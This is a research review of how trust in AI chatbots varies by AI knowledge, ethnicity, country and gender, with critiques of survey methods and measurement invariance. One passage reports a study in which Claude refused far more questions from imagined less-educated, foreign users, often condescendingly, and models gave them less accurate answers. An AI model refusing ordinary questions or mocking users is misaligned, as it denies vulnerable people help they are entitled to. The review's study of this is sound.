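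Tully and colleagues then tested what people knew about AI and found the reverse in most of their seven studies. They measured "receptivity", or how inclined people are to use AI, which is closer to reliance than to trust. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and got 17 answers right on average. They also rated how they would use a tool like ChatGPT for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). A student with ten more correct answers would typically score half a point lower on this scale. In a representative sample of 1,006 US adults, people with lower test scores were more inclined to prefer AI to a human for five tasks. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in this preference.

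Tully and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks that judging a joke takes a sense of humour may be awed that a machine can do it, while someone who knows that the machine is matching patterns in text will be less impressed. If they are right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the final study it reversed, and people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it for those tasks.

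Careless answers could produce a similar pattern, because people who click at random will do badly on a test and also report using tools they have never opened. In another of the studies, 401 paid online workers reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, and those with low test scores reported more use. This result barely changed when Tully and colleagues controlled for scores on a general knowledge test, which careless people would also fail, so carelessness is unlikely to be the full explanation.

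In the studies by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less, but they also rated it as more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. They appear to have had more performance trust and more moral trust. People can trust AI without wanting to use it, so these results seem consistent with the 23-point gap in trust between people with and without AI training, and with research cited by Everett and colleagues in which people with more AI competence reported more trust in it.

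The studies also measure knowledge differently. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people to rate their own knowledge and skills and to report any training. Sixty per cent believed they could use AI effectively, though only 39% had any training and 48% reported limited knowledge. These self-ratings partly measure confidence, and confident people may trust a tool more readily because they expect to catch its mistakes.

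What people have learned probably also affects their trust. A workplace course may teach an employee to write better prompts, while a computer science student learns why a chatbot makes up references. This fits the Edinburgh survey and the ChatGPT interviews, in which practice was associated with more trust and knowledge of what can go wrong with less.

### Ethnicity

There is less evidence on ethnicity. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the same US survey by race and ethnicity. The questions are again about how people use AI and what effects they expect it to have, so the figures in the table don't measure performance trust or moral trust.

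| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 46% | 49% | 49% | 70% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| AI will affect them personally for the better | 21% | 23% | 20% | 41% |
| AI will affect them personally for the worse | 33% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Not sure how AI will affect them personally | 18% | 24% | 27% | 10% |

Asian adults are the only group in which more people expect AI to benefit them than to harm them. This difference remained after Gottfried and colleagues controlled for gender, age, income and education.

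The figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers and probably come from a small sample. Asian people make up roughly 6% of US adults, so a survey of 5,119 that mirrored the population would include about 300. A percentage based on 300 people has a margin of error of nearly six points, and weighting the answers usually increases it. Sampling error could explain a difference of five points, but not a lead of more than 20 points in chatbot use. "Asian" also groups together people whose families come from countries with very different levels of trust in AI. In the international survey, 76% of people in India were willing to trust AI, compared with 28% in Japan.

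White, Hispanic and Black adults are about equally likely to use chatbots but use them for different things. About 31% of Black users turn to them for emotional support or advice, compared with about 15% of white users. This gap could reflect greater trust among Black users or differences in access to affordable therapy.

A survey of how trust differs by ethnicity would need separate questions about accuracy and fairness, since a Black user might think a chatbot is right about tax law but object to how it portrays Black characters.

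### Country

Unlike most population surveys, the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey asked separately about something close to each kind of trust. Sixty-five per cent of people agreed that AI systems have the technical ability to give accurate, reliable output and a helpful service, which is performance trust. Only 52% agreed that the systems are safe, secure and ethically sound. This second question matches moral trust less closely. It covers fairness, avoiding harm and respecting privacy, but it also covers security, which can fail because engineers were incompetent. Both figures combine answers about all four subjects, so neither is specific to chatbots.

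*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same survey, reports that people in all 47 countries had more confidence in AI's ability than in its safety and ethics. In Egypt, 83% had confidence in its ability and 72% in its safety, compared with about a half and a third in Finland. The two countries differ by more than 30 points on either measure, while the gap between ability and safety is only 11 points in Egypt and about 17 in Finland. Countries where more people trust AI's ability are mostly also countries where more people trust its safety.

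Fewer people were willing to trust AI than thought it capable. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, and 44% were willing to trust generative AI, the category closest to chatbots. Willingness to trust AI was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), and ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Gillespie and colleagues report that the difference between emerging and advanced economies remains after they account for age and education.

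Some of that difference may come from answering habits, because people in some countries agree more readily with survey questions or choose more extreme answers. This is a serious problem because the survey counts everyone who answers above the middle of a seven-point scale as willing to trust AI. Across all countries, 35% were unwilling, 19% were neither willing nor unwilling, and 46% were willing. If everyone had held the same opinions but answered one point higher, the 19% in the middle would have counted as willing, raising the total to 65%. That increase is slightly larger than the whole gap between emerging and advanced economies, although one point is a large shift for a habit to cause.

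Two other results suggest the gap is at least partly real. People in emerging economies were less likely to feel worried about AI (56%, compared with 64% in advanced economies), whereas a habit of agreeing with everything should have made them report more worry. They also use AI more, with 80% using it at least every few months, compared with 58%. Answering habits also can't easily explain why ability scored higher than safety everywhere, since the same people answered both questions.

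The survey was online, so in countries such as Nigeria and India it missed people without internet access, who are likely to be poorer. People on low incomes trusted AI much less than high earners did, so the trust figures for these countries may be too high.

Surveys of people's feelings about AI show broadly similar regional differences. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several international surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Being excited about AI or trusting a government to regulate it is different from trusting a chatbot.

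According to Everett and colleagues, Dang and Li's review found average trust in AI systems to be 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. These scores measure how much people trust AI on average, not the percentage of people who trust it. If everyone in a country chose "somewhat willing" on a seven-point scale, the average would be 67 out of 100, but the Melbourne survey would count 100% as willing.

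The two sources also give conflicting results for Spain. Its average is the lowest that Everett and colleagues quote from the review, but in the Melbourne survey it was among the most trusting of the advanced economies, with just over half of people willing to trust AI. The review combines studies of many kinds of system, so if researchers mostly studied hiring software in one country and medical AI in another, the two averages would differ even if the two publics held the same views. Japan ranks low in both sources and Singapore fairly high, so the rankings aren't arbitrary, but a single country's score is weak evidence of how much its people trust AI.

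Comparisons between countries also conflict on how knowledge of AI relates to trust. Tully and colleagues matched an index of AI "talent" in 27 countries with an Ipsos survey from late 2021. When a country's talent score was twice as high, receptivity to AI was about six points lower on a 100-point scale, or about four points lower after they allowed for income, education and life expectancy. Respondents in countries with higher talent scores were less likely to agree that they trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies, which is partly a matter of moral trust. Yet in the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies were more trusting and more of them reported AI training (50%, compared with 32% in advanced economies). The talent index is based on job titles, programming activity and coursework, so it mostly reflects how many specialists a country has, and the wider public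 may still know very little about AI.

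## What could explain the differences between groups

One group might report less trust in chatbots than another because its members have used chatbots less or are more cautious about risk. They might have seen chatbots stereotype people like them, or they might get worse answers than other users. They might also care more about privacy, or less about whether a chatbot seems human. These explanations imply different patterns of performance trust and moral trust.

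| Explanation | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Less experience with chatbots | Lower | No clear change |
| More caution about risk | No clear change, but less reliance | No clear change, but less reliance |
| Biased output | No clear change | Lower |
| Poorer service | Lower, if people notice | Lower, if the service is rude |
| More weight on privacy | No clear change | Lower, if people doubt their chats are private |
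| Less weight on human-likeness | No clear change | Lower, if a warm manner reassures everyone else |

The prediction about caution comes from the model by Mayer and colleagues, in which people deciding whether to act compare their trust with the risk they see. Even if a cautious woman and a bold man agree that a chatbot is honest and right nine times in ten, only the man might act on its advice.

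### Experience

Experience with chatbots may explain the gender gap in trust. In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, regular users trusted chatbots' answers far more than other people did, and men and women with similar habits trusted them about equally. But if some women use chatbots less because they trust them less, a comparison among regular users leaves those women out and can hide a real gap.

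Practice and training may also have different effects. *A multidimensional analysis of generative AI adoption in academia*, a study of students, found that women reported more training in generative AI while men reported more hands-on experience. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported less use of AI, less knowledge of it and more anxiety about it than men, so the effects of inexperience and anxiety are hard to separate.

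Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, tested whether knowing more about AI goes with a smaller gender gap in use. They used 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, and matched people from the first year with similar people from the second. Among adults under 36, frequent use was 27 percentage points higher for men whose self-rated understanding of AI was higher than their 2023 match's (46% against 19%). For women the difference was 13 points (31% against 18%), which could be due to chance. If anything, better understanding went with a wider gender gap, but men may be readier than women to say that they understand AI.

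### Caution about risk

In November 2023, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. The researchers also offered a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. Men and women who took the gamble saw AI as about equally risky, and the gender gap appeared only among people who preferred the certain money.

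In an experiment within the survey, people read about an employer considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that the AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. When that chance was 100%, men and women supported the plan about equally. At 30%, support averaged 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty" (*Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, 2026).

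The experiment can't quite establish that, because a 30% chance of more jobs is both less certain and worse than a 100% chance. Women hold many of the clerical jobs that AI could replace, so some may have expected to lose out. The questions were also about the economy, not chatbots. Still, the result fits the pattern in Britain, where women were more pessimistic than men about the effects of chatbots but trusted the chatbots' answers about as much.

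Stephany and Duszynski conclude that concern about harm to society deters women from using generative AI more than it deters men. In their data, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used it at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on mental health (16.8 points) and among those who worried about the environment (9.3 points).

Some of Stephany and Duszynski's own figures cast some doubt on the idea that worry keeps women away from AI. Among people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society, the gap between men and women was still 4.7 points, hardly smaller than in the whole sample. Among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, it was only 6 points. The widest gap, 45.7 points, was among people who worried about mental health and said they understood AI well. But the study included groups as small as 50 people, and a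 gap between 25 men and 25 women has a margin of error of more than 20 points.

Women are more anxious than men about some aspects of AI, but not all. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of about 1,150 people, women were slightly more afraid that machines would revolt, while men were slightly more anxious about interacting with AI and losing their jobs to it.

### Privacy and human-likeness

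*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) examines how trust forms among people who use chatbots for emotional support. The researchers surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, Spain, Italy, France, Germany and the Netherlands in November 2025. Of the 4,641 people who gave valid answers, 1,343 had used a chatbot this way, and the analysis covers only them.

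In the researchers' model, four judgements about a chatbot influence how much people trust it and how much benefit they see in it. Trust and perceived benefit then influence how often they use it. Privacy had the strongest link with trust (standardised coefficient 0.486), followed by personalisation (0.261) and human-likeness (0.153), which combines empathy with seeming like a person. People who saw more bias trusted the chatbot slightly less (−0.111). Perceived benefit had a stronger link with use (0.476) than trust did (0.348).

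The trust score combines performance trust and moral trust. One of its four statements is that the chatbot gives credible information, another is that it is honest about what it can and cannot do, and the other two are more general.

The researchers then compared groups. The table shows how many points trust tended to rise with each extra point in a person's rating of privacy or human-likeness, and how many points use tended to rise with each extra point of trust. A dash means the paper reports no significant difference between the groups.

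| Group | Privacy and trust | Human-likeness and trust | Trust and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.516 | – | – |
| Men | 0.368 | – | – |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.376 | 0.183 | 0.416 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.428 | 0.230 | 0.708 |
| Aged 45 and over | 0.514 | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Britain and United States | 0.576 | 0.303 | 0.418 |
| Italy and Spain | 0.384 | 0.044 | 0.205 |
| France, Germany and Netherlands | 0.459 | 0.139 | 0.594 |
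| No degree | 0.556 | – | 0.077 |
| Undergraduate degree | 0.416 | – | 0.556 |
| Postgraduate or professional degree | 0.376 | – | 0.511 |
| Low social position | 0.611 | −0.048 | 0.145 |
| Middle social position | 0.388 | 0.153 | 0.364 |
| High social position | 0.475 | 0.148 | 0.482 |

People placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social position. The differences by social position are the least certain, because the overall test for them was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.08).

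The gender result is less certain than it looks. One table in the paper lists 660 men and 681 women, and another lists 681 men and 660 women, so one of them has the labels swapped. An error confined to a table wouldn't affect the result, but if the labels were swapped in the analysis, privacy matters more to men's trust than to women's. Even with the right labels, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15 times in 1,000, and the researchers compared ten such links between men and women. The difference would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

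Privacy and trust also overlap in this questionnaire. One of the privacy statements, "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", measures moral trust. Some of the link between privacy and trust is therefore a link between moral trust and trust in general.

A stronger link between privacy and trust for women would not in itself mean that women trust chatbots less. Suppose a man and a woman trust a chatbot equally when both rate its privacy at 4 out of 5, and a data leak then lowers both ratings to 2. If privacy affects trust as the model assumes, her trust falls by 1.03 points and his by 0.74, which leaves hers about 0.3 points lower. If better safeguards had instead raised both ratings to 5, she would trust it more than he would. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to privacy explains a "well-documented gender gap in AI trust", but they don't report men's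 and women's average trust. For the gap, they cite Stephany and Duszynski, who measured use.

The paper's main conclusion is that older people, people without a degree and perhaps people of low social position "bypass" trust and use chatbots for their practical benefits. Another possible explanation is statistical: people who trusted a chatbot also tended to see benefits in it, and when two predictors are so closely related, it is hard to separate their associations with use. In people without a degree, the coefficient was 0.077 for trust and 1.219 for benefits. In people aged 35 to 44, it was 0.708 for trust and 0.351 for benefits. The two coefficients add up to between 0.98 and 1.34 in every age, region and education group, so the model may be splitting a similar total differently in each group.

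The regional differences also have more than one possible cause. Bias was clearly linked to lower trust only in Italy and Spain (−0.332), and personalisation mattered most in France, Germany and the Netherlands (0.471). The researchers suggest that privacy matters so much in Britain and the United States because these countries lack a data protection law like the European Union's. But Britain kept its own version of that law after leaving the Union, and half of the people in this group were British. The British users were also unusual, since 45 of the 184 reported having a PhD, compared with one or two in a hundred British adults.

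### Biased output and poorer service

In the emotional support study, perceived bias was only weakly linked to trust, and the link did not differ significantly between men and women. This suggests that biased output isn't the main reason women trust chatbots less. Bias could still explain lower trust among people whom chatbots portray worse. Only two of the 1,343 users were non-binary or of another gender, and in the interviews, the people who knew more about bias trusted ChatGPT less.

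The measure of bias is also open to question. All five of its statements describe a chatbot without bias, for example one that "avoids making biased assumptions about my gender", and the researchers appear to have reversed the scores. Someone who agrees with every statement in a questionnaire would seem to see no bias and to trust chatbots a lot, which would link perceived bias to trust even without any experience of bias.

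Chatbots can also serve some people worse without stereotyping anyone. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions with a short biography of an imaginary user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude was also less accurate on average for women than for men, while the other two showed no clear difference.

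Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. Claude told one imaginary user that a question seemed to be outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

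Newer models have replaced all three, and few people give a chatbot their biography, although chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have as much information about them. The problem has not been limited to those models. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical decisions in which LLMs referred LGBTQ+ patients for mental health assessments too often.

Poorer service can lower trust only if people notice it, and users don't see the better answers that other people receive. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers followed a consistently wrong adviser at least as often as a right one. Less accurate answers might therefore leave performance trust almost unchanged. Condescension is much easier to notice, so poor service could most clearly affect moral trust.

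### Whether the gap is in trust at all

Before explaining a gap in trust scores, researchers need to check that it reflects a difference in trust. Suppose men and women trust a chatbot equally, and a questionnaire measures their trust with four items, one of which is "someone you can count on". Women rate this item 0.8 points lower on average because more of them find it odd to call software "someone". If men average 5 on every item, women average 5, 5, 5 and 4.2. The women's subscale score, the mean of the four items, is then 4.8, which is 0.2 below the men's despite equal trust. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, this gap would be about as large as the gender gap on the TILLMI scales.

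A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Statisticians describe a person's rating of an item as

rating = *a* + *b* × trust + error,

where *a* is the item's starting level and *b* is how steeply the rating rises with trust. They test for invariance in three steps:

1. Configural invariance means that the items form the same factors in every group.
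2. Metric invariance means that *b* is the same in every group for each item, so researchers can compare how trust is related to other things.
3. Scalar invariance means that *a* is the same too, so they can also compare averages.

In the example, *b* is the same for men and women but *a* is 0.8 lower for women on one item, so the questionnaire would pass the metric test and fail the scalar one.

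Amat-Lefort and colleagues tested their questionnaire only as far as metric invariance, and it passed for gender, age, region, education and social position. They can therefore compare the links between privacy and trust across these groups, but they would need the scalar test to say that women trust chatbots less. For regions, the basic model's fit was also 0.888, just below the usual minimum of 0.90.

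The Human-AI Trust Scale by Sun and colleagues went through more demanding tests and passed all of them for gender. The researchers then found no significant difference in trust between men and women. That round of the research included about 850 women and fewer than 600 men, enough to very probably detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. This result is some of the best evidence against a general gender gap in trust, at least among members of online panels in China and the United States.

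The scale was only partly comparable between China and the United States. Chinese and American participants with the same level of trust rated some items differently, so the two countries' raw averages shouldn't be compared. Sun and colleagues had to let those items differ between the countries in their model.

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports scalar invariance for gender, for whether students were the first in their family to attend university, and for whether they studied science and technology subjects. That scale measures reliance, so it can't answer questions about trust. Sun and colleagues note that researchers who develop trust scales don't consistently test for invariance. These tests also require more than one question.

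### Why one survey can't identify the cause

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her divorce and later learns from a lawyer that the advice was wrong. After that, she uses and trusts the chatbot less and begins to worry about what the company will do with what she told it. In a survey, she would report little use, low trust and high concern about privacy. One researcher could conclude that inexperience had lowered her trust, and another that privacy concerns had, although the wrong advice caused all three.

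Most studies of these explanations are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answers once. A correlation between privacy and trust in such a survey could arise because people trust a chatbot that seems private, or because they assume that a chatbot they trust will keep their secrets. People who like a chatbot overall could also rate it higher on both. Amat-Lefort and colleagues relied on theory to decide which factors affect which in their model, and a model in which trust affects privacy ratings might fit the same answers about as well. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that their matched comparison has the same limit, because different people answered in each year.

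Researchers could test possible explanations with randomized experiments. For example, they could tell a randomly chosen half of a chatbot's users that it deletes every conversation immediately, then see whether women's trust rises more than men's. Measuring performance trust and moral trust separately would help, because a privacy promise should raise moral trust without giving users a reason to think the chatbot's answers are more accurate.

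### When lower trust is the better judgement

Stephany and Duszynski object to treating the group with less trust as the one with a problem. They argue that if women use AI less because they take its harms seriously, men's behaviour should not be the standard, and that reducing the harms would be a better response than training women to be more confident. However, people who start using a useful tool late may still fall behind at work.

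A group that trusts chatbots less doesn't necessarily judge them more accurately. For example, a woman might distrust a chatbot's tax advice because data centres use a lot of electricity. That is a reason to object to the industry, but not a reason to think the advice is wrong. Trust surveys measure only what people expect from chatbots, so to find out which group's trust is more accurate, researchers would have to compare each group's expectations with the results it actually gets.

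Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time for native English speakers and 80% of the time for everyone else, and both groups expect it to be right 90% of the time. A survey would find no gap in performance trust, even though the second group trusts the chatbot too much. If those users learned from experience to expect 80%, a ten-point gap would appear. A campaign to close that gap by raising their trust would lead them to overestimate the chatbot again.
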